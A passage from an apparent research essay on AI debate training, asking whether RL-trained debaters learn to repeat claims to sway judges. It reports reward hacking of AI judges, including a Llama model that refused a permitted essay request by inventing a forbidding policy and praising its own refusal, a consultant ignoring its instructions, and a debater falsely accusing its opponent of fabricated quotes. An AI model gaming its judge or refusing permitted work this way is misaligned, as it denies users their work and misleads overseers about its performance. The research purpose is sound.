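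χ is not a direct estimate of *r*, because Enke and Zimmermann hid the repeated information inside averages, whereas a debater who says "overloaded" twice repeats it openly. Their task is closer to a debate in which someone presents three arguments that all depend on one witness. For open repetition, an *r* of 0.5 is probably too high.

An experiment with identical messages gives a lower figure. In *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall*, Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles (2022) showed people a series of comments about a photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The comments appeared one at a time, each with its writer's username, and one writer's comment appeared up to six times. Participants then said how many people saw each colour, with extra pay for correct answers. Since the colour a person sees in the picture doesn't change, a repeated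 comment from the same writer adds no information.

The study had 1,028 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave wildly wrong answers. Those who saw a comment six times overcounted by about one person on average, so they had counted the comment roughly twice instead of once. The five repeats together therefore had about the same effect as one new message, which makes *r* about 0.2. The overcount grew more slowly with each further repeat, so *r* was probably above 0.2 for the early repeats and below 0.2 for the late ones.

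By the time a comment had appeared five times, 90% of participants correctly said that some messages had been repeated, but noticing this didn't fully stop people from overcounting. Sassine and colleagues attribute the overcounting to people forgetting who sent a message. They propose that a person counts a message again unless they remember getting it from the same sender, and that messages from other senders interfere with that memory. If they are right, *r* is the chance that the judge fails to recognise a restatement as something the same debater has already said.

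A judge should overcount repeated claims less often with two debaters than with eight or ten strangers. Participants also overcounted less when they knew the question beforehand, as a judge does, and when they disagreed with the person repeating the comment. But debaters can reword a claim each time they repeat it, and Sassine and colleagues, who used exact copies, point out that people find repetition harder to spot when the wording changes.

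The psychological estimates also imply values of *r*. The best guess for the illusory truth effect seemed to be that making a claim three times instead of once wins an attentive judge's vote two percentage points more often. If the claim is worth 0.6, *r* is then only about 0.07. A repeat would add 0.04, less than the false side's nearly worthless spare point would. The cautious upper figure of ten percentage points implies an *r* of about 0.34, and at that value the false side in the example should certainly repeat itself. So it is quite possible that repetition is worthwhile only for a debater with nothing else to say, at least when the judge is paying attention and the debate is short.

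### When both sides repeat themselves

Arnesen and colleagues observed that judges should not become more accurate when debaters are rewarded for a tactic that works equally well for true and false claims. In the worked example, judges become less accurate because the side with fewer good arguments uses the tactic more. The table shows what happens as *r* rises and each side makes the best use of its three slots, still assuming no loss of credibility.

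| *r* | True side's best choice | False side's best choice | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three points | All three points | 58.7% |
| 0.2 | All three points | Best point twice, then the 0.3 point | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | All three points (repeating does equally well) | Best point twice, then the 0.3 point | 52.5% |
| 0.6 | Best point twice, then the 0.4 point | Best point three times | 51.0% |
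| 1 | Best point three times | Best point three times | 50.0% |

When *r* is above two-thirds, both sides say their best point three times and nothing else. Their best points are equally strong, so each side has an even chance of winning. The true side loses the advantage of having more good arguments, because the judge hears only one of them.

The outcome can be worse if the false side has one striking claim and little else. Suppose its points are worth 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. The total is still 0.95, so with a careful judge the true side wins 58.7% of the time. But at *r* = 0.2 the false side does best by making its striking claim three times, which lowers the true side's chance of winning to 54.5%. At *r* = 0.5, double counting lowers it to 42.6%. The true side can't prevent this by repeating its own best point, because that point is weaker.

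Repetition would have an even larger effect without an opponent or a limit on length. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a result by Levy and colleagues that a single sender can make a receiver with correlation neglect believe almost anything by sending many suitably correlated signals. A consultant, who argues with no opponent, is in a similar position. In the model above, with *r* = 0.2, a consultant who makes a claim worth 0.6 once moves an undecided judge to 65%, and one who makes it ten times moves the judge to 84%. The second figure would be lower in practice, because later repeats count for less in Sassine and colleagues' data.

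After a rebuttal, it isn't clear which weight the judge counts again when a claim is repeated. When Debater B in the ferry example produces the passenger count, the judge might lower the overloading claim's weight from 0.6 to, say, 0.1. Repeating the claim at *r* = 0.2 then adds only 0.02 and wastes a slot. Alternatively, the judge might fail to connect the passenger count with the claim it answers, leaving the claim at 0.6 and entering the count separately on B's side. Repeating the claim then still adds 0.12, and B has to use words repeating the count to keep up. We can't tell from the model which case is more realistic, because it ignores the order in which the judge hears things.

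### Is the false side really short of arguments?

So far the false side has had the weaker reserve of arguments, and the conclusions depend on this. If the labels in the worked example were swapped, repetition would help the true side, raising its chance of winning from 41.3% to 47.5% at *r* = 0.5. The true side could easily have the weaker reserve. A true answer may rest on one decisive fact, as Debater B's does on the count of 212, while the false answer has several superficially plausible arguments. In technical subjects, most of the true side's arguments might also be too hard for the judge to follow, leaving few that could persuade the judge.

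The theory of debate offers one reason to expect a lying debater to run out of new things to say before an honest one does. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way, and so on, until she is making a false claim about a single number that the judge can check. She can't divide the range any further, so all she can do is repeat the false claim.

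Few real questions divide up so neatly. Irving and colleagues also intend a debate to follow a single line of argument, so a debater who switches to a different argument concedes the point. A judge who followed this rule would give Alice no credit for a restatement and would not add up separate arguments. The judge in the model is less strict and gives a debater credit for whatever it says next, even if it has left an objection unanswered.

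The more serious difficulty is that a debater can make things up. Suppose the false side in the example can replace its spare point with an invented one worth 0.3. Its total becomes 1.2 and the true side wins 52.5% of the time, the same as when the false side repeated itself at *r* = 0.5. Repeating would then be better than inventing only if *r* were above 0.5. At *r* = 0.2, any invention worth more than 0.12 is better than a repeat. A debater that was good at inventing points would therefore not repeat itself, and a developer could not conclude from the lack of repetition that it was arguing honestly.

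Inventing new falsehoods is risky because each one has to fit with the earlier ones and gives the opponent something new to disprove. It is also harder when the judge can check the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that when debaters reveal parts of a source too large for the judge to read, debate works only if what they reveal can't be a lie, and many experiments verify quotations for this reason. A debater defending a false answer can then quote only genuine passages that happen to look favourable, and there may be just one or two of them. Repetition is most attractive in this position, so a protocol that prevents fabrication could make repetition more common.

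## Would reinforcement learning discover that repetition pays?

A debater trained with reinforcement learning would probably learn to repeat claims if the judge rewarded it, because language models already repeat themselves and a debater can restate a claim in almost any speech. Repetition is less certain to become a strong habit. If restating a claim adds only about two percentage points to the chance of winning, other tactics may help much more. The judge in training is also usually an AI, and AI judges differ enormously in how they respond to a repeated claim.

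### Does the debater ever try it?

To find out how much a model's starting habits matter, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Their judges had known flaws, such as accepting a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They calculated each flaw's exposure, which is the share of the model's outputs that used the flaw multiplied by the share of those outputs that the judge accepted.

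In 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. The researchers had to add examples of the flaws to the model's fine-tuning data first. It would probably have found none by itself, since only 19 of its 174,760 answers used any of the 14 types they studied.

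Debaters can start repeating themselves without that help, as the Llama transcript from Arnesen and colleagues shows. If one speech in five restates a claim, a training step with 256 speeches, the number of outputs per step in Lyu and colleagues' runs, would include about 51 restatements.

Those speeches must also do better than the others, which is the harder requirement. With the algorithm Lyu and colleagues used, a habit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other outputs on the same prompt. In one run, exposure predicted that the model would first exploit the judge's acceptance of text posing as a system message. The judge accepted such text 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% acceptance rate for the model's outputs overall. The habit did not grow in 300 steps, and the model exploited a different flaw.

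Lyu and colleagues also give a score that allows for this:

*p*(*a* − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is the share of outputs with the habit, *a* is how often the judge accepts those outputs, and *q* is how often it accepts the model's outputs overall. A flaw that appears in 4% of outputs and works 61% of the time, when the judge accepts 21% of outputs overall, scores about 0.039. These figures are typical of their runs. If a fifth of speeches restate a claim and win 52% of the time, while the rest win 50%, repetition scores about 0.006. Training would push about six times harder towards the flaw than towards repetition.

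A debater whose judge has crude flaws would therefore probably learn to exploit those first, but it might still learn to repeat itself later. In the mathematics experiment, exploiting one flaw took up the whole answer and left no room to exploit another, whereas a debater can fabricate a quotation and repeat a claim in the same speech.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes how quickly a model finds a judge's bias from how quickly it then exploits the bias more. Debaters would probably find a judge's bias toward repetition easily, because they repeat themselves anyway, but learn to repeat themselves more only slowly, because each restatement gains them little.

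### Which words get the credit?

Lyu and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every word in the output gets the same advantage, including the words of any restatement in a winning speech.

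This is a crude way to learn from one debate, but many of the errors cancel out over thousands of debates. A phrase that doesn't affect the verdict appears in winning and losing speeches alike, so training makes it more likely about as often as it makes it less likely. A restatement that persuades the judge appears more often in winning speeches, so training makes it more likely overall. Sharing the credit therefore slows learning but doesn't misdirect it.

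Learning is even slower when a whole debate gets a single verdict, because credit is split between a restatement in the last turn and everything the debater said before it. Arnesen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing pairs of speeches that follow the same earlier debate.

The side that usually loses learns more from each win. In a group of eight outputs where a share *q* succeeds, each success has an advantage of √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)). This is 0.94 for a debater that wins half the time and 1.87 for one that wins a fifth of the time. Lyu and colleagues saw models exploit flaws only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often one of the few successes in its group. A debater defending a false answer may be in a similar position. However, each loss is also penalized less when losses are common, so the overall training signal for a two-point gain is only about 25% larger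 for the weaker side.

### Tactics that work on every question

How strongly training reinforces a tactic depends on how much the tactic gains and how often the debater can use it. The count of 212 passengers wins the debate about the ferry but is useless in any other. If restating a claim gains two points in every debate, training reinforces it as much, on average, as an argument that gains 40 points but applies in only one debate in twenty.

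Finding the right passage in a source also helps on every question, and it helps far more than repeating a claim. But the debater has to search the source, recognise what matters and explain it, and a weak model may rarely manage all three. Restating a claim is easy because the words are already in the transcript. Lyu and colleagues' model learned similarly easy tricks, such as answering every problem with the same brace. Kenton and colleagues also found that judge hacking generalises easily.

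Still, not every form of repetition works on every question. In the earlier worked example at *r* = 0.2, replacing the weakest point with a repeat helps the false side by 1.7 percentage points but hurts the true side by 4.5. In self-play, one model argues both sides equally often, so always doing this would hurt it by 1.4 points on average. To gain from repetition, it would have to learn to repeat itself only when it was short of arguments. It could learn this because it has access to the source and the answer it must defend, but the rule is more complicated than always repeating.

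Ending each speech with a one-line restatement of the main claim is a simpler habit. It takes little room from other arguments and could help either side, so it is probably the first form of repetition that training would teach. The model would restate true claims as readily as false ones. It would learn to repeat a claim instead of answering a rebuttal only later, if at all.

### How many verdicts it takes

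Suppose that repetition raises a debater's win rate from 50% to 53%. To confirm this, an experimenter would compare debates with and without restatements. By the usual standard, the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of debates needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

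where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates. The answer is about 4,400, or 8,800 debates in total.

| Win rate with repetition (50% without) | Debates needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 53% | 4,400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 60% | 385 |

If Carro and colleagues had split their 507 human judgements evenly between two conditions, they could have reliably detected only gains of about 12 points or more.

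Training doesn't have to meet this standard, because the algorithm adjusts the model after every batch of verdicts instead of waiting for strong evidence. Suppose a debater restates its claim in half of its speeches. Each win with a restatement makes it slightly more likely to restate, and each loss with one makes it slightly less likely. After 1,000 verdicts, an experimenter with the same data would have only a 16% chance of detecting the three-point gain, but the combined adjustments would favour repetition about 83% of the time.

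The experimenter and the training process face equally noisy data. With 1,000 verdicts, a gain of 0.03 has an expected effect about 0.95 times the random error (0.03 multiplied by the square root of 1,000). The experimenter looks for an effect at least 1.96 times the random error, while training moves towards repetition whenever the measured effect is above zero. Training will sometimes move the wrong way, but less often as verdicts accumulate. Lyu and colleagues gave their model 76,800 scored outputs in each run. With that many verdicts, even a gain of 0.02 would have an expected effect more than five times the random error.

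A developer can notice the habit with much less work by counting restatements than by measuring win rates. If the share of speeches with a restatement rose from 20% to 30%, about 290 speeches from before training and 290 from after would be enough to detect the increase, and nobody would need to judge a debate. This would show that the debater had become more repetitive, but not that repetition had helped it win.

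At ten minutes each, 76,800 human verdicts would take 12,800 hours, which is why developers usually rely on a proxy judge.

### The penalty for changing too much

Many training methods penalize the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the trained model often produces things that the starting model would rarely have produced. Developers choose a number β that sets how much each unit of drift costs. If a win is worth 1 and restating a claim raises the chance of winning by Δ, the best trade-off between winning and drifting multiplies the starting odds of restating by

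exp(Δ/β).

With a gain of two points, a debater that starts out restating its claim in 20% of speeches would end up doing so in 23% at β = 0.1, 65% at β = 0.01 and nearly all at β = 0.001. The penalty can keep the habit from growing much only if it is large compared with the gain. A penalty that large would also stop the debater from learning good arguments that gain just as little.

The penalty is also less of an obstacle to repetition than to a rare trick. Going from repeating claims in 20% of outputs to repeating them in every output adds 1.6 units of drift, whereas going from using a trick in one output in 10,000 to using it in every output adds 9.2.

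Developers sometimes leave the penalty out, as Lyu and colleagues did. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also left it out by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where they trained models on general writing and instruction-following tasks. When they added a penalty, their models still exploited AI judges that score an answer without reasoning about it first.

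### When the opponent learns too

In self-play, the opponent learns whatever the debater learns. If both start to repeat themselves, the average win rate stays at 50%, so a developer who watches only that number won't notice the change. Both debaters still have an incentive to repeat themselves. In the simple model of a judge who adds up arguments, a repeat adds the same amount to a debater's total whether or not the opponent also repeats, so a debater that stopped would do worse.

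An opponent could remove the incentive by learning to point out the repetition, if this lowers the debater's credibility enough with the proxy judge. If the judge ignores the objection, training won't reward it. The objection also has to emerge during training, and it is useful only against debaters that repeat themselves, so it will probably become common after repetition does. Repetition might then decline, and so might the objection, since it would no longer help the opponent win. The two habits could rise and fall in turn, so how repetitive the final debater is might depend on when the developer stops training.

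### How AI judges respond to a repeated claim

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor repetition in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. All three models are now obsolete. The padded answers were also longer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

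*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models for the illusory truth effect. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts each and could comment on or share them. One post appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with separate runs for each. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

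| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma and Qwen responded about twice as strongly to five exposures in one conversation as the students in the 1977 experiment did to three sessions. Bouleimen and colleagues say that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because repetition raised Qwen's ratings on every measure, most of all importance. A debater benefits from a higher truth rating whatever causes it, so this distinction hardly matters for debate, though it does for psychology.

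Implausible claims gained most from repetition. According to the line Bouleimen and colleagues fitted to Gemma's ratings, repetition adds about 1.6 points to a statement the model would otherwise rate 2, but only about 0.1 to one it would rate 6. If a judge responded like this, repetition would favour the debater with the less believable answer. However, these models were reading posts, and nobody asked them about truth until the end. In people, judging truth from the start greatly reduces the effect of repetition.

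In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models a task closer to a judge's. The models read one or more news reports that made a claim about an invented person, then said whether the claim was true. Without a report, they accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the share of the 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Ten copies, ten outlets |
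|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 44% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 85% |

A debater who repeats itself is most like the single outlet that prints the same report three times. Such repetition made phi4 about three times as likely to accept a false claim, but made no real difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets instead, so one debater could not exploit it by repeating itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost anything after one report, so a debater would have little reason to repeat a false claim to such a judge.

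Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when three outlets each worded it differently. A debater who rewords its own claim might have the same effect, but the model might instead have treated the different wordings as a sign that the outlets had reported separately. Metales and colleagues did not test three wordings from one outlet, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 were less likely to accept a false claim after seeing ten copies of it than after seeing three. Length doesn't explain this for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the false claims when Metales and colleagues mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. A debater trained with such a judge would probably learn to use a few repetitions per debate.

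The reports had less effect when the models already favored an answer. After three copies of a report, phi4 accepted 24% of falsehoods about well-known facts, up from 7% with no report. Debate is meant for questions where the judge doesn't know the answer, so the larger effects, which occurred when the models didn't already favor an answer, are more relevant. However, a debate judge also hears an opponent.

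Telling an AI judge about the repetition doesn't reliably fix the problem. When a note explained that all three reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. Llama 3.2 and phi4 mostly ignored the note. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also reports that repetition can change which source a model prefers, and that prompting doesn't sufficiently correct this. In that study, fine-tuning worked better when combined with a prompt about the sources' credibility. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prompting was also unreliable against other biases in three larger models. It greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option in a list, but slightly worsened errors of judgement such as anchoring.

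An AI judge might also fail to notice the restatements. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had people mark nine kinds of potentially biasing passages in 50 news articles. More than half, 338 of 592, restated a claim, sometimes in new words. Six leading models then tried to find the marked passages. The best scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while two human annotators scored 0.50 against each other. These scores cover all nine kinds together, so the models may be better or worse at spotting restatements alone.

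### What happens when a model trains against an AI judge

The experiments so far gave AI judges fixed texts. Training is a harder test, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. To study this, Liu, Yu and colleagues treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, which ran from 0 to 9, and then trained three other models to get high scores from the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, while others gave one immediately.

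Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting it. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the exploitation. When models trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

At least for the Llama model that Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected, the late jump came from refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that prohibited it, and then praising the refusal. The model did this in all of the more than 100 outputs they checked. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about good habits, for example, the model repeatedly wrote that the policy forbids writing essays, and twice wrote that it "correctly refused the task". The large judge accepted the invented policy and gave the answer a 9.

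This model learned in training to repeat a falsehood to a judge, and the judge believed it. But its output also contained a fake end-of-response marker and text that resembled an official policy. Nobody tested whether the score would drop without the repetitions, so they may have contributed nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained another model by having a judge compare pairs of answers, and it also learned to insist repeatedly that its answer was good.

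The slow start also means that debate training that shows no strange behaviour after a few hundred steps may still produce it later. The Llama model's training judge scored outputs for up to 1,200 steps, and a shorter run would have missed most of the change.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples did little to predict whether models trained against it would keep improving. A 14B judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect. A 4B reasoning judge scored slightly less, 85.9, yet only the models trained against the reasoning judge kept improving when gpt-oss-120b scored them. A model standing in for human judges could likewise agree well with them on ordinary debates but score the repetitive debates that training might produce quite differently.

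### When the proxy judge and people disagree

If the proxy judge ignores repetition, a debater should learn to repeat itself less wherever a restatement takes up space that a useful argument could fill. But if people are susceptible to repetition, any that remains will still sway them, and tests with the proxy won't reveal this. The opponent will also have had little practice at objecting to repetition, because doing so didn't help it win in training. The weakness could then appear when the developer shows the debates to people or starts to train on human verdicts.

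If the proxy is more susceptible to repetition than people are, the debater learns to repeat itself in a way that may make people trust it less, as in Koch and Zerback's newspaper experiment. Human judges would probably notice the repetition quickly, which makes this mistake easier to catch. It still harms training, because the side with the false answer wins debates it should lose, and the model gets less reward for finding good arguments.

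Training the proxy on human verdicts would not necessarily fix either problem. If restating a claim sways people by two points, the effect in 1,000 verdicts is only about 0.6 times the size of the random error, which is too small for the proxy to learn reliably. Its response to repetition will then depend mostly on the model it started as, and the differences between phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much that can vary. If the effect on people were ten points, 1,000 verdicts would be enough for the proxy to learn it.

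*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model has begun to exploit its proxy. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs. A constant difference between their grades is harmless, but a growing one suggests that the model is learning what the training judge in particular rewards.

This works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the weakness. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the same trick fooled both gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning judges that had learned from it, so the scores they gave rose together. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the trained Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. A developer who wants to know whether people would fall for a debater's repetition therefore has to test it on people at some point. Detecting a ten-point change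 in how often the debater beats a fixed opponent would take about 385 human verdicts before training and 385 after, but a two-point change would take 9,800 each time.

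## Have models trained to persuade a judge become repetitive?

In the most directly relevant experiment so far, a model trained to persuade a judge without an opponent ended up repeating almost everything it quoted. Models trained to debate each other learned to quote about twice as much as before. The experiment used an AI judge and measured repeated quotations, not repeated false claims.

### A consultant that copied its first speech

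Arnesen and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B to debate and another to act as a consultant. Both argued over questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. In a debate, each side gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The consultant also gave two speeches, and had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

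Both models first learned by imitating speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. They then trained for two rounds on the verdicts of the finetuned GPT-4-Turbo judge. Each round added 7,512 pairs of speeches. The table compares the models before and after these two rounds, on 433 questions that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Debaters | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 31% to 67% (against other versions of the debater) | 36% to 50% (judge accepts its answer) |
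| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% (barely significant) |
| Judge accuracy | Up 4 percentage points | No clear change |
| Correlation between win rates under the training judge and under an untrained GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, even though it was prompted to present "novel material that the judge has not seen before". Like the critics that Kenton and colleagues told to be honest brokers, it seems to have learned to ignore an instruction that didn't help it win.

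Arnesen and colleagues print transcripts for two questions. In both, the trained consultant's second speech copies the first almost word for word and breaks off at the same place, where it reaches the length limit. One question is about why Burnett, who collects dead soldiers from space, wanted to pick up a 99th body. The trained consultant says five times in each speech that Burnett wanted to end the war and not just go home. Before training on verdicts, the consultant already repeated this point, but only five times across both speeches, and its second speech included two new quotations.

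In the other transcript, the consultant repeats a false statement. In the story, Skkiru accuses a man called Bbulas of rigging a lottery to come between Skkiru and his girlfriend, Larhgan. The trained consultant quotes this accusation but says that Larhgan made it, which can't be right because the speaker complains of a plot to "break up things between Larhgan and me". The consultant repeats the mistake in its second speech, along with everything else from the first. It was arguing that Bbulas was jealous, which the quotation supports, so it may have been repeating a false statement in favour of a correct answer.

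### Did the copying persuade the judge?

The consultant became more persuasive as it became more repetitive, for false answers as well as true ones. Its win rate rose from 36% to 50%, while the judge's accuracy was about 68% throughout the consultant's training, with no clear trend. If accuracy was exactly 68% both before and after, the share of the consultant's correct answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to 68%, and the share of its wrong answers accepted almost doubled, from 18% to 32%.

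But this doesn't show that copying persuaded the judge. Arnesen and colleagues didn't test the same speeches with and without the repetition, and the consultant also changed in other ways. For example, it quoted less, and in the Burnett transcript its quotations lack the mark that showed the judge they were genuine.

The second speech may not have mattered much. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models to give only one speech, and the judge was as accurate with one speech as with two. If the first speech mostly settled the judge's decision, the consultant would have lost nothing by copying that speech in the second. Copying could then have become more common without making the consultant more persuasive.

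The size of the change also suggests that persuasion wasn't the only cause. If training had fully converged, it would have multiplied the starting odds of a given kind of speech by

exp(*γΔ*/β),

where *Δ* is how much more confident that kind of speech leaves the judge, *γ* scales the reward and β penalizes drift. For the consultant, *γ* was 10 and β was 0.5, so the multiplier is exp(20*Δ*). Suppose that half of the second speeches were copies before training. For 98% of them to be copies afterwards, copying would have to raise the judge's confidence by about 19 percentage points. The consultant's win rate rose by only 14 points in total. Win rates and confidence are different measures, but this comparison suggests that copying was either very common before training or spread further than its effect on the judge can explain.

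The judge may also have been poorly prepared to penalize copying. Some of its training data came from consultancies run by Khan and colleagues, in which people gave a verdict after three speeches. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge only the first speech of each consultancy and the final verdict, so it couldn't learn from these examples how people react when a consultant's second speech adds nothing new.

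The judge's instructions were to consider whether the consultant would have had better arguments if it had been defending the correct answer. By that standard, a second speech with no new evidence should count against the consultant, but the judge accepted the trained consultant's answers more often than before.

The results with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, also suggest that the consultant had learned to exploit the judge it was trained with. Arnesen and colleagues compared how often each version of the consultant won under the two judges and found a correlation of only 0.51, so versions that did well with the training judge did not reliably do well with GPT-4o. We don't know how much of this difference was due to repetition, or whether people would have responded more like the training judge or like GPT-4o.

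### What the trained debaters did

The debaters improved more than the consultant. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of the time against the version trained only by imitation. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, both on questions the imitation-only debater could answer correctly and on those it couldn't.

Arnesen and colleagues attribute this partly to the debaters' use of evidence. The system marked each quotation as genuine or not, so the judge knew which ones to trust. A debater who quotes more gives the judge more reliable information about the story, even when defending the wrong answer. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o also matched those under the training judge almost perfectly, which suggests they had learned something generally persuasive, at least to models from the same company.

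However, a debater can raise its count of quoted words by quoting the same passage twice, and the trained debaters did this in the printed transcripts. They also repeated claims without giving any evidence. In one debate, about how many times a passenger called Mrs Perkins runs into an actress, one debater has to argue for "twice" and the other for "once". In its second speech, the first debater quotes nothing, but says three times that the correct answer is "Twice" and three times that it has presented the evidence. Its opponent says three times that the correct answer is "Once". The answers can't both be right, so at least one trained debater was repeating a false claim after a rebuttal.

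Training on verdicts probably didn't cause this repetition. On the same question, the imitation-only version got stuck in the loop about the "first and second meeting", so it was at least as repetitive. The trained debaters' speeches are consistent with training having rewarded better evidence while leaving some repetition in place. But two questions are too few to tell whether debaters repeated themselves more or less after training.

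The other printed debate, about whether a man wanted a permanent marriage, has a clearer example of a repeated falsehood. In its opening speech, one trained debater gives two quotations and says of each that its opponent's quotation "is not found in the text". It can't have known what its opponent would quote, and both passages are genuine. In its second speech, it again says its opponent's quotation is not in the story, then gives as the real wording exactly what the opponent quoted.

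The two earlier versions of the model did not make this accusation when they debated the same question, so the debater might have learned it from the verdicts. The judge had instructions to distrust quotations that were not in the story, so accusing the opponent of inventing one could persuade a judge who didn't check the marks. This is only one example, though, and the model might have occasionally made the same accusation before training. The debater also seems to have been defending the correct answer, since the quotations describe a temporary arrangement, so a debater might learn to repeat a falsehood even when it is arguing for the right answer.

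### How an opponent might discourage repetition

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a judge notices unsupported assertions more easily next to a speech with better evidence. If so, the consultant could win by repeating itself because the judge had nothing to compare its speech with. A debater that did the same would look worse than its opponent and get less reward.

This wouldn't require the opponent to refute anything, and Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation mattered to their judge. To find out what did matter, they turned the consultancy into something like a debate in stages:

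| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The two consultants never saw each other's speeches, so they couldn't reply to each other. Even so, hearing both accounted for seven of the nine points between a single consultant and a debate. The debaters' replies accounted for at most the other two points, and some of that difference may have come from the debaters' training instead.

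The models that gave only one speech allow a cleaner comparison. When two speakers give one speech each without seeing the other's, a debate is the same as a pair of consultants except for how the models were trained. From halfway through training onwards, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. So an opponent can apparently affect what a model learns even if neither replies to the other.

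The simple model of a judge who adds up arguments doesn't predict this, because its values for double counting (*r*) and lost credibility (*c*) don't depend on what the opponent says. Arnesen and colleagues' explanation holds only if an opponent with fresh evidence lowers *r* or raises *c*, and nobody has measured whether that happens.

There is also a simpler possible explanation for why only the consultant became so repetitive. Before its second speech, a debater reads its opponent's opening, which gives it something new to write about, while a consultant reads only its own first speech. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so the consultant may have copied itself because it had nothing else to respond to. If so, giving the consultant a list of questions to answer might reduce the copying as much as an opponent would.

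The two models' training also differed slightly. *γ* was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy, so the same gain in the judge's confidence had a larger effect on the consultant. In debate, a kind of speech that gained two points would become 1.32 times as likely relative to the alternatives, compared with 1.49 times in consultancy. This gap is too small to explain why the consultant behaved so differently, but it could have made the difference in behaviour somewhat larger.

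### An earlier attempt with Claude 2

Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes an earlier attempt to train debaters on the same kind of reading questions. Two copies of Claude 2 argued for opposite answers, each giving a single speech without seeing the other's. The reward was the difference between the judge model's scores for the two answers, so the winner gained what the loser lost.

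Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed partly because the models didn't engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent for several rounds. When each debater gave only one speech, training did make them more persuasive. But unlike in Arnesen and colleagues' study, the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant, and stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Debate training therefore doesn't always teach models to use more evidence.

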